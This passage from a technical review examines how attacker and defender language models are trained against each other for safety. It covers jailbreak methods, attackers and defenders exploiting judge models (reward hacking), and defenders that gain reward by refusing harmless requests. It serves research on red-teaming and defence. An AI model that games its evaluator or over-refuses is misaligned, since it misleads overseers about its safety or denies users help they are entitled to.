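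Some of this improvement came with a drop in the 7B model's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, from 98.5% to 94.0%. Self-play also gave the defender more training examples. With the supervised training included, the 7B model still did better on WildJailbreak (48.9% compared with 56.6%, where lower is better), but it did no better on DAN or HarmBench. Training against the shared attacker therefore helped the defender, though a separate attacker might have helped more.

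### Safety Self-Play

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports a direct test of sharing, with the opposite result. Its system, Safety Self-Play, uses one model to attack and defend on 5,000 harmful goals. A judge scores each reply from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{\text{score}-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=1-r_{\text{att}}$$

The system also stores failed cases so the model can retry them. When an attack receives a reward below 0.5, its goal goes into the attacker's pool, and when a defence does, the attack goes into the defender's pool. The system prioritises cases with low rewards and few replays, and removes a case once the model handles it well enough. Each pool levelled off at about 80 cases.

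The researchers removed parts of the system in turn, and in one version they split the model into a separate attacker and defender. The table shows some of their attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. GCG uses a model's gradients to search for attacks, and PAIR has another language model refine them.

| Version | GCG | PAIR | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2 | 80.4 | 92.4 |
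| Two separate models | 5.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| One model, no replay | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Full system | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Across four base models and six kinds of attack, the version with two models did worse than both the full system and the shared model without replay in all 24 comparisons. One possible reason is that learning to write attacks helps a model recognise them, in which case $g_A\cdot g_D$ would be positive. But the brief description of the two-model version doesn't show whether each model received as much training as the shared one. Both designs removed more than 90% of the successful attacks on Qwen, so sharing made a fairly small difference.

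The shared attacker was strong too. In tests on six other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, its success rate was always within 1.5 points of that of Jailbreak-R1, a method that trains only an attacker. On GPT-4o, the shared attacker succeeded 59.0% of the time and Jailbreak-R1 57.5%. If sharing weakened the attacker, the effect was too small to put it behind a specialist.

The defence results need more caution because the game uses only harmful goals. A defender could earn the maximum reward by always refusing, so the always-refuse equilibrium is possible here too. After training, the Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The other defences in the comparison refused more, but the researchers give no figure for the untrained model. The Qwen model's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K also fell from 91.6% to 87.2%.

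The researchers also plotted both roles' rewards during training. Without replay, the rewards mirrored each other and oscillated around 0.5, which the researchers attribute to repeated forgetting. With replay, both rewards rose. The two rewards for any exchange add up to 1, so they can't both rise on the same exchanges. The curves must therefore average over different cases for each role, and a rise in both doesn't by itself show that both roles became stronger.

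The flat reward curves are equally hard to interpret. Training the Qwen model without replay still reduced PAIR's success rate from 80.4% to 5.5%, so the defender became much better at resisting outside attacks even though its reward against its own attacker stayed near 0.5.

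## Can the reward or the judge hold both models at a poor standoff?

A reward curve depends on the judge as well as the opponent. Each side learns whatever earns it points, and the judge may give points for something easier than a real jailbreak or a safe, useful reply. If both sides find such shortcuts, training can settle on them even when the two are evenly matched and search well, because any change would lower their reward.

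### Winning without a jailbreak

The attacker can take a shortcut by making the defender write gibberish. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame partly to prevent this. They want the defender to meet harmful requests with a deflection, a reply that engages with the user but offers only safe information on a related subject. They instruct the judge to score the defender's replies to these requests from 0 to 10. A good deflection gets 8 to 10 and a plain refusal gets 3 to 5. Unreadable text gets 0 to 2, the same as a full answer to the harmful request.

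In a zero-sum game, getting the defender to produce nonsense would therefore earn the attacker as much as getting a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker would have little reason to look for jailbreaks, and the defender would mostly practice staying coherent.

The attacker can also change the request. AdvGame's judge compares the reply with the original request and doesn't see the attacker's prompt. If the attacker turned a question about baking into one about gardening, a helpful defender would answer the gardening question, and the judge would treat the reply as dodging the baking question. The attacker would win even though the defender had done nothing wrong.

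*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result. When attack success was the attacker's only reward, the reward kept rising, so the attacker seemed to be getting stronger, but its prompts gradually lost the intent of the harmful requests. In one case, the request was for a social security number, but the attacker's prompt contained only rules for formatting the reply. The judge gave such prompts high rewards even when they didn't reliably produce harmful replies. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the judge.

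### When the judge misses harmful replies

The defender's best-known shortcut is to refuse everything. Wen and colleagues guard against it with a separate reward that penalises both refusing safe requests and answering unsafe ones. A defender that writes unsafe replies the judge rates highly is harder to guard against, because the problem doesn't show in the scores.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this kind of exploitation on mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was rewarded when a judge built from the same model approved its answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When a control experiment rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores stayed level. The inflation was weaker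 with a Llama model, whose judge was stricter from the start and passed 13% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for the Qwen judge.

There is no answer key for checking whether a reply is safe, and training the attacker won't expose the judge's mistakes, because the same judge determines the attacker's reward. In the earlier example, family 1 attacks succeed 10% of the time and fully learned family 2 attacks succeed 60% of the time. Suppose the judge recognises only one in ten of the harmful replies that family 2 produces. Family 2 then appears to succeed only 6% of the time, so training favours family 1 even if the attacker has fully learned both.

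A better search would have moved the original pair out of the standoff, but it can't do so for this pair because family 1 really is the attacker's best strategy under this judge. The defender loses almost no reward for its 60% weakness, so training does little to correct it.

### AdvGame's rewards

AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models in a game that is not zero-sum. The judge rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. It rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so that the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

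The table shows what this changes for a harmful request. The scores are illustrative, but the defender's follow the published scale.

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender's score for deflection | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |

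The zero-sum reward gives the attacker the same score whether the defender produces gibberish or a harmful answer, while AdvGame's reward credits it only for the harmful answer.

To stop the attacker from changing the subject, another judge checks whether each prompt keeps the meaning of the original request. A prompt that fails this check always loses to one that passes, and the defender doesn't train on it. This is stricter than Self-RedTeam's rule, which only requires that rewrites of harmful requests stay harmful and rewrites of harmless ones stay harmless.

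*Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues, by contrast, that zero-sum rewards stabilise self-play and prevent degenerate solutions in which both models' rewards rise together. Pollack and Blair likewise saw mediocre circles as a danger only outside zero-sum games.

The two positions are compatible, because the gibberish problem also depends on what the defender's score measures. It arises when a zero-sum game also scores the defender on the quality of its replies. The judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* scores how fully a reply complies with the harmful request. Gibberish would presumably score low, so the attacker would gain nothing from it even though the game is zero-sum. The same is true of AdvGRPO, where Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender one minus the attack reward on harmful requests.

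AdvGame's reward leaves some room for the arrangements that Pollack and Blair feared. An informative reply that leaks minor operational details scores 6 or 7, more than a plain refusal, and the attacker would probably get some credit for the defender's compliance too. A defender that hasn't learned to deflect cleanly would therefore gain more by leaking a little than by refusing. This arrangement isn't stable for a more capable defender, because a clean deflection scores higher still.

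### One training step in AdvGame

For each request, the attacker writes two prompts. If a prompt keeps the request's meaning, the defender writes two replies to it, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the two prompts using the better reply to each. This means the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender, which led to a slightly better final defender in the researchers' tests.

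Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. For the defender, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the model matches its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was in the reference model. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

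Comparing pairs may also make disengagement less likely, because a judge given the results of two failed attacks might still identify which came closer to succeeding. If the results don't really differ, its choice only adds noise.

AdvGame generates its training texts with moving averages of the attacker's and defender's weights, not the latest versions, and also uses these averaged models as its final attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95. Under the usual definition, each step moves the average 5% of the way towards the newest weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few dozen steps. Their printed formula instead puts 95% of the weight on the newest model, which would result in very little averaging. Pollack and Blair used the same 5% step to update their backgammon champion.

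### What the unique equilibrium assumes

Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium, unlike the simplified game behind Self-RedTeam's theorem. The penalty for drifting from the reference model makes this possible. A defender with two equally good replies could otherwise mix them in any proportion, but the penalty makes one mixture better than all the others.

Suppose the defender has only two possible replies, $a$ and $b$, and the judge prefers $a$ with probability $P$. If preferences reflect an underlying score for each reply, as DPO assumes, the best mixture satisfies

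$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A unique equilibrium can still be poor if the judge is biased. AdvGame sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Suppose the reference model gives unsafe reply $a$ 10% of the time, and the judge mistakenly prefers it to safe reply $b$ 60% of the time. The judge's preference multiplies the odds of the unsafe reply by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so at equilibrium the defender gives it 86% of the time.

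The claim also assumes tabular policies, in which each probability can change independently of the others, unlike in a neural network. Even for tabular policies, a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that AdvGame's training steps will reach it.

The equilibrium analysis also assumes that the defender sees the original request and whether it is harmful, whereas the trained defender sees only the attacker's prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the best behaviour depends on the original request. If the attacker can use the same wording to disguise a harmful request and to restate a harmless one, a defender that sees only the wording can't handle both correctly. Its best reply then depends on how often the attacker uses the wording for each. The uniqueness argument doesn't cover this defender because it treats the defender's problem as independent of the attacker.

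### Results on Qwen and Llama

Before training, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 69.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, 31.6% on HarmBench's ready-made attacks and 36.3% on DAN. AdvGame cut all three rates to about 10% or less, while compliance with WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts fell by about six points. GPT-4o judged these tests and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the training, so the gains can't come only from exploiting quirks of the training judge, unless GPT-4o shares them.

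Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the model under test. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to refine its prompts, but it explores several branches at once. The table gives success rates in per cent. AdvGame's own attacker gets ten tries at each request and succeeds if any of them works.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
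| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame has a large advantage over Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, but none against GCG, which can produce unreadable text. This is consistent with AdvGame's training, since the drift penalty keeps the attacker close to human language.

The Qwen model kept most of its general abilities. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, while its score on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

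The Llama results were more mixed. The Llama defender's compliance with WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. Paulus and colleagues think compliance fell because the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that would have taught the defender not to refuse them. Consistent with this, compliance was better in training than on the validation prompts.

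If they are right, the reward was sound, but the attacker was too limited to make the defender earn it on difficult cases. They didn't pair the Llama defender with a stronger attacker to test this.

### Which parts of AdvGame matter?

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and retrained the Qwen model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
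|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker learned to produce prompts in the right format but was never trained to make them more effective. Its defender still achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Most of the gain therefore came from the rest of the system and from practice on an ordinary model's rewrites. The rewrites are more varied than a fixed list of attacks because the attacker writes new ones throughout training.

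Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the attacker kept improving, because an attacker that stalled on the first day of training could have produced a defender that scored almost as well.

The trained attacker may still have mattered for the harder cases, since it roughly halved the success rate that remained on WildJailbreak. But Paulus and colleagues report only one figure for each version and don't give the spread across runs. AdvGRPO's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak, and if AdvGame varies as much, the 8.1-point gap between its two versions could be chance. Tests with PAIR and TAP might show more clearly what the trained attacker added, but the published ones don't include the fixed-attacker version.

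When the judge scored one response at a time, the reward curves looked better for both models, but the resulting defender was worse. Each run's curves came from its own judge, so they reflect different standards. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the single-response judge was easier for the models to exploit.

A likely reason is that language models don't score consistently from one reply to the next. When the judge scores two replies separately, a quirk of wording can determine which gets the higher score. Reading them together lets the judge apply the same standard to both.

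Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a seven-billion-parameter one, the same size as the defender, also led to higher training rewards. The researchers again suspected exploitation.

Removing the moving average did the most damage. Paulus and colleagues suggest that models overfit to recent changes when they write their own training texts with their latest weights. Averaging may also dampen cycling, as averaging strategies does in rock-paper-scissors, but the parallel is loose because averaging a neural network's weights isn't the same as averaging its strategies.

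Averaging didn't help AdvGame's GRPO variant, which was safer when the latest models wrote the training texts. DPO can learn from texts that another model wrote, whereas GRPO works best with a model's own recent output.

The GRPO variant was also less stable and did worse on Qwen, where WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time. But its reported results use the single-response judge, because the pairwise judge made it safer but noticeably less useful. The comparison with DPO therefore mixes the effects of the training algorithm and the judge. On Llama, the GRPO variant reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 1.5% but answered only 45.6% of the adversarial harmless prompts, so much of its safety came from not helping.

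None of these experiments isolates the effect of the non-zero-sum reward. Paulus and colleagues predict that a zero-sum AdvGame would produce a weak defender, but they didn't train one. The version without averaging still had separate models, pairwise judging and the non-zero-sum reward, yet it did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so those three features together are evidently not enough. The reward may still be necessary for the full method's results, and a zero-sum run with everything else unchanged would show whether it is.

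### Training the judge as well

A frozen judge keeps its blind spots throughout training, which gives the other models time to find them. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. All three start as copies of the same Qwen3 model. In each round, the attacker trains for 200 steps, then the defender for 50, then the judge for 50.

The judge sorts replies into three categories. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a plain refusal 0 and a safe, helpful reply +1. The attacker earns points for succeeding against the defender and two other models, and for keeping the meaning of the original request. It loses points for repeating itself.

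The judge trains on the prompts and replies that the attacker and defender produce. Several outside models vote on the correct label for each, so the judge gets no reward for agreeing with either one. Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If three voters each mislabel 10% of replies independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge learns those mistakes.

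Both the attacker and defender improved against outside opponents. Over 16 rounds, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against a small Nemotron model. GPT-5.2 judged these attacks, so the gains don't depend on the judge used in training. Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks from the JailbreakBench test set against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, while the defender's scores on reasoning tests barely changed.

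These results are hard to reconcile with a standoff in which neither side improves. They are weaker evidence about the defender's usefulness, because the training prompts all started from harmful requests and Tan and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. The reward favours safe guidance over refusal, but nothing in training tests whether the defender answers harmless questions directly.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its size. On 3,000 test replies, accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion one and from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion one. The researchers built the test from replies written to fit one of the three categories and kept only those where a second labelling system agreed. This filtering removed many borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

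The two smaller defenders also became safer, even though their judges were wrong on more than a third of these fairly clear cases. A judge that confuses refusals with helpful guidance could still steer a defender away from unsafe replies. The accuracy figures don't show whether that was the usual mistake.

It is also unclear how much it helped to train the judge. Tan and colleagues tested a version in which only the attacker trained, but not one in which the attacker and defender trained with a frozen judge.

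*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a model trained together can collapse into shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them. In TriPlay-RL, the outside voters provide some correction, but only for mistakes they don't make themselves. If they all overlook one kind of harmful reply, the judge learns to call it safe and helpful, and the defender earns more reward for writing it than for refusing. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, and all three models appear to be doing well.

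Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors could grow from round toround, and that one model improving much faster than the others could lead to a poor equilibrium. The survey describes a possible remedy: training an opponent to find cases the judge gets wrong, so that the judge has to learn to handle them. Neither player does this in an ordinary attacker–defender game, since both benefit from high scores from the judge.

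A judge that changes during training also makes the reward curves harder to interpret. The defender's average reward may rise because its replies are safer, because the attacker is weaker, or because the judge has become more lenient. Rescoring replies from different rounds with one fixed outside judge would reveal a shift in the trained judge's standards, but it would miss errors that both judges make.

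## Does the attacker run out of new attacks?

Even with an accurate judge and evenly matched sides, an attacker can stop trying new attacks. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever has worked, so once it finds one good disguise, it tends to use it for nearly everything. The defender then gets little practice with other disguises. Several experiments have found this, but their results differ on whether a defender that keeps adapting prevents it.

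### Why one success crowds out other attacks

In the earlier two-family example, the attacker avoided family 2 because its half-learned attacks from that family did worse than its attacks from family 1. An attacker can also drop a strategy it has already mastered. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. The attacker's average success rate is between the two, so the weaker strategy scores below average and the policy gradient makes it less probable, even though half its attacks work.

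The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this effect. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the policy that best balances reward against the penalty:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the success rate of prompt $x$. If the reference model uses both strategies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the better strategy makes up 73% of the attacks. If $\beta$ is 0.01, it makes up more than 99.99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only counteracts the effect of that goal, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which increases the reward for rare successes.

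Once the defender learns to resist the attacker's favoured strategy, the attacker would benefit from switching, but by then it may rarely produce anything else. If an alternative strategy makes up one in 10,000 of its attacks, a batch of 1,536 attacks has only about a 14% chance of including it at least once.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar ending for AdvGRPO. Once the attack reward levelled off, neither model improved further, and more training risked overfitting the defender to a narrow range of strategies. They therefore kept the version of the defender from when the reward levelled off.

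### Measuring the loss of diversity

Chris Tava of Microsoft measured the narrowing in two studies published in November 2026. The earlier one, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three runs in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker trained against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each run had 12 rounds, and in each round the attacker received two GRPO updates and then the defender received one DPO update. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. It was not rewarded for variety, and its instructions let it choose its own strategy.

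After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours. An encoder turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on behaviour $b$ after update $u$, the attacker has retained this share of its original diversity:

$$\text{retention}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

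By the end, the three attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, their first attempts succeeded against the untrained defender on 85%, 58% and 77% of the behaviours, up from 4% or less. Disengagement can't explain the narrowing, because the share of training groups with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%.

In two runs diversity rose well above its starting level before declining, and no run fell below 0.75 until at least the tenth update. Part of the later drop occurred because attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention in the three runs was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but also after seeing all three runs below the 0.75 threshold, so the timing may slightly exaggerate the decline.

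An automated classifier sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The final share was 79% in one run but 32% in another, where three other families each made up 17% to 30%.

### Narrowing against a frozen defender

These runs couldn't show whether the changing defender had caused the narrowing by blocking attacks one after another. To test this, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three new runs of 24 attacker updates each. One repeated the earlier setup, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate while training the defender. The paper also reanalysed the three earlier runs, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

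| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half-size attacker steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attack success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Attacks with the most common opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

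The success rates are all measured against the untrained defender, so they can be compared across runs. The last row gives the number of training attacks that began with the same four words. By the end of training, the attacker was using one pattern for most of the 96 behaviours.

The attacker trained against the frozen defender lost half its diversity within 12 updates, even though that defender never learned to block anything. An attacker's range of attacks can therefore narrow without an adapting defender. An adapting defender may delay the narrowing, since diversity fell below 0.75 six updates later in the co-trained run than in the frozen one.

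The evidence for a delay is weaker because Tava ran each version only once. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. After 12 updates, the four co-trained runs from the two studies had an average diversity of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Under the usual statistical assumptions, about one in thirteen new co-trained runs would land as far from that average as the frozen run did.

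Smaller steps also seem to have delayed the loss of variety more than they prevented it. When Tava compared checkpoints with similar success rates between 40% and 60%, the half-step attacker was less diverse than the co-trained one, although each range contained only a few checkpoints.

### Where the narrowing starts

Tava's explanation is that some attacks succeed more often from the start, and that rewarding only success amplifies the difference. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general at all 72 updates, including the first. In all three new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous batch had succeeded. The increase was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed.

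The late stages of the co-trained run resemble the example with success rates of 60% and 50%. Attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and all others 52%. For several updates before and during this period, attacks without the opening had a negative average advantage, so training discouraged them even though they worked about half the time.

Tava ruled out some technical causes. Each update used at most 512 attacks, but these were as varied as the full set. A few unusually large updates might have helped start the narrowing, but attacks also narrowed in the half-step run, which had no such updates.

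The causal link is untested because Tava never changed the reward. Adding a reward for variety while keeping everything else the same would test it directly. In the earlier runs, attack families that were overrepresented among the successes didn't reliably become more common at the next update, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations were higher in the new runs, at 0.30 to 0.65. A single classifier judged every attack, so the favoured pattern may also partly reflect that classifier's biases.

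Neither study shows a standoff. Attack success against the co-trained defender rose during training and reached 57% to 65% in the last four batches, about as high as against the frozen defender. The co-trained defender had learned to prefer refusals on its training examples, but the attacker still succeeded with the pattern it used most. Tava didn't run the planned held-out tests, so the studies don't measure how much the narrowing weakened the defender against other attacks.

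### New words, same strategy

An obvious remedy is to make the attacker's writing less predictable. Bullwinkel's group tried two ways of controlling token entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of one). They trained three Qwen attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender. The first had no entropy control. The second received a bonus for less predictable opening tokens whenever its average entropy fell too low. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which rescales each token's contribution to the update to keep entropy steady.

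| Attacker | Token entropy | Attack success | Embedding distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety slightly but lowered attack success by ten points, and a stronger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The researchers read samples and found that the dominant strategy hadn't changed. Attackers with no control and those with OPEFO almost always presented the request as part of a novel. The bonus added settings such as documentaries and training courses, but each attack still placed the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario.

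Token entropy misses this because it mixes two kinds of variety. If every text belongs to one strategy, the entropy of the attacker's texts splits into

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{strategy}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{strategy})$$

An attacker with one strategy and 1,000 equally likely wordings has higher entropy ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$) than one with ten equally likely strategies and ten equally likely wordings of each ($\ln 100 \approx 4.6$). An attacker can easily raise its entropy by rewording a strategy that already works, since this needn't reduce its reward.

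AdvGRPO rewards the attacker for following an assigned strategy, which gives the attacker another reason to narrow its range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, or adding a reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones. But assigned strategies can't fully explain the narrowing, because Tava's attacker chose its own strategy and its attacks still became less varied.

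Measures based on shared words can fail to detect that attacks are becoming more alike. In Tava's new runs, attacks on the same behaviour shared few three-word sequences before training, and this overlap barely changed during training. But the average embedding distance between them fell from 0.211 to 0.109 in the co-trained run.

*PIPETTE* (2026), which trains attackers to write prompt injections, finds the same weakness in rewards for diversity. An attacker can earn these rewards by rewording a few strategies, while its coverage of unfamiliar attacks levels off. *PIPETTE* instead keeps a record of the strategies the attacker has used and rewards attacks that the record doesn't cover. Old entries stay in the record, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

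Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of strategy. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the attacker used the families of attack more evenly, but attacks within each family grew more alike and the total distance fell. Yun's group, by contrast, found high embedding distances between attacks that came from only a few categories of harm. They therefore also compare the categories directly, but these describe only the subject of an attack, so an attacker could use the same disguise for every subject and still score well.

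### Why did Self-RedTeam's attacker stay varied?

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports a very different result. Liu's group compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, trained through self-play, with one trained against a fixed defender. After roughly 200 steps, they collected about 250 attacks from each, using the same seed prompts, and had GPT-4o assign every attack to one of 35 published tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 29.8% of the self-play attacker's.

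The researchers also calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the tactic shares in bits. Five equally common tactics would give 5. The result was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 under self-play.

Both groups found that the attacker's range of attacks narrowed faster when the defender didn't adapt. They disagree about what happens when the defender does adapt, which may be partly because they measure variety differently. The same formula gives about 2 effective families at the end of Tava's most concentrated run and about 4 at the end of its most mixed one, yet both runs lost nearly the same share of their embedding distance. An attacker that looks narrow by embedding distance, Tava's main measure, can therefore look fairly varied in a count of tactics. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different categories and Tava classified only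 successful attacks.

The choice of seeds may add to the difference. Tava measured how much the attacker repeats itself on one harmful behaviour. Liu's group pooled attacks on many subjects and included rewrites of harmless prompts, which may require different tactics. On the harmless seeds alone, the gap was smaller, with about 3.3 effective tactics with the fixed defender and 4.9 under self-play.

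The two attackers in Liu's own experiment shared the same seeds and training algorithm, so neither can explain the contrast between them. But self-play changed two things at once, making the defender adapt and also training the attacker's weights to defend. Defence training might keep those weights from settling on one kind of attack. If so, an attacker with separate weights would narrow its attacks more.

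Private reasoning also seems to affect attack diversity. When Liu's group removed it from self-play, attacks were less diverse than with any other method they compared. This conflicts with their conclusion that coevolution, rather than any particular part of the training, keeps attacks varied.

The amount of defender training is perhaps the most likely reason the two groups' results differ. Self-RedTeam trains both roles at every step, and its attacker's success rate fell as the defender improved. In each of Tava's rounds, the attacker took up to 128 small optimisation steps and the defender only about 12. The common pattern kept working, so training did not push the attacker to abandon it. Tava notes that more extensive defender training could produce different results, but neither group tested this by changing only the amount of defender training.

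### Making old attacks stop working

Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, is designed to make successful attacks stop earning reward. The researchers train an attacker against a victim model for a set period, then fine-tune the victim to refuse the successful attacks collected so far. They then return the attacker to its original weights, clear its memory of past attacks and start again. The reset matters because a specialised attacker may almost never produce the alternatives it now needs.

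The researchers train the final defender on the pooled attacks from every round. This keeps early attacks in the training data, so the defender is less likely to lose its resistance to them.

*Active Attacks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) adds this procedure to an existing attacker based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets). GFlowNet training is meant to sample many good prompts in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones, but Yun's group found that it still settled on a few easy kinds of attack.

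In cross-play, attacks from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a victim trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks. Ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a victim trained on the new method's attacks. The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates. Because the smaller rate is less than one success per thousand attacks, one or two more per thousand would have cut the ratio sharply. The 31% rate is more informative because it shows that training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks left the victim vulnerable to many of the new method's attacks.

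The average defence rate across four victim models was 99.7% after training on Active Attacks, 91.0% after training on the ordinary GFlowNet method, and 82.9% after training on a method with a novelty bonus. The test attacks came from all the methods, including Active Attacks, so the models trained on Active Attacks had some advantage. Its prompts also transferred to larger models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a defence rate of 98.0% after training on them and 61.9% after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks.

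Retraining the victim added only 1 hour 18 minutes (roughly 6%) to a run of about 22.5 hours. The researchers tested one victim on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and its scores barely changed. But neither those benchmarks nor the defence rate would reveal over-refusal.

Yun's results support the idea that an adapting defender can keep an attacker looking for new attacks, provided that the defender blocks the old ones. They are stronger evidence that the attacker varies the subjects of its requests than that it varies how it disguises them, since many of the published examples are plain questions and the main diversity measure uses categories of harm.

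The diversity of attacks levelled off after about five rounds. The researchers conclude that a few rounds are enough to cover the range of possible attacks. But each new attacker starts from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the attackers may only have run out of attacks that a model of that size was likely to find. Restarting with a larger attacker against the final victim could help show which explanation is right.

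## Do many opponents, or old ones kept in play, prevent stalling?

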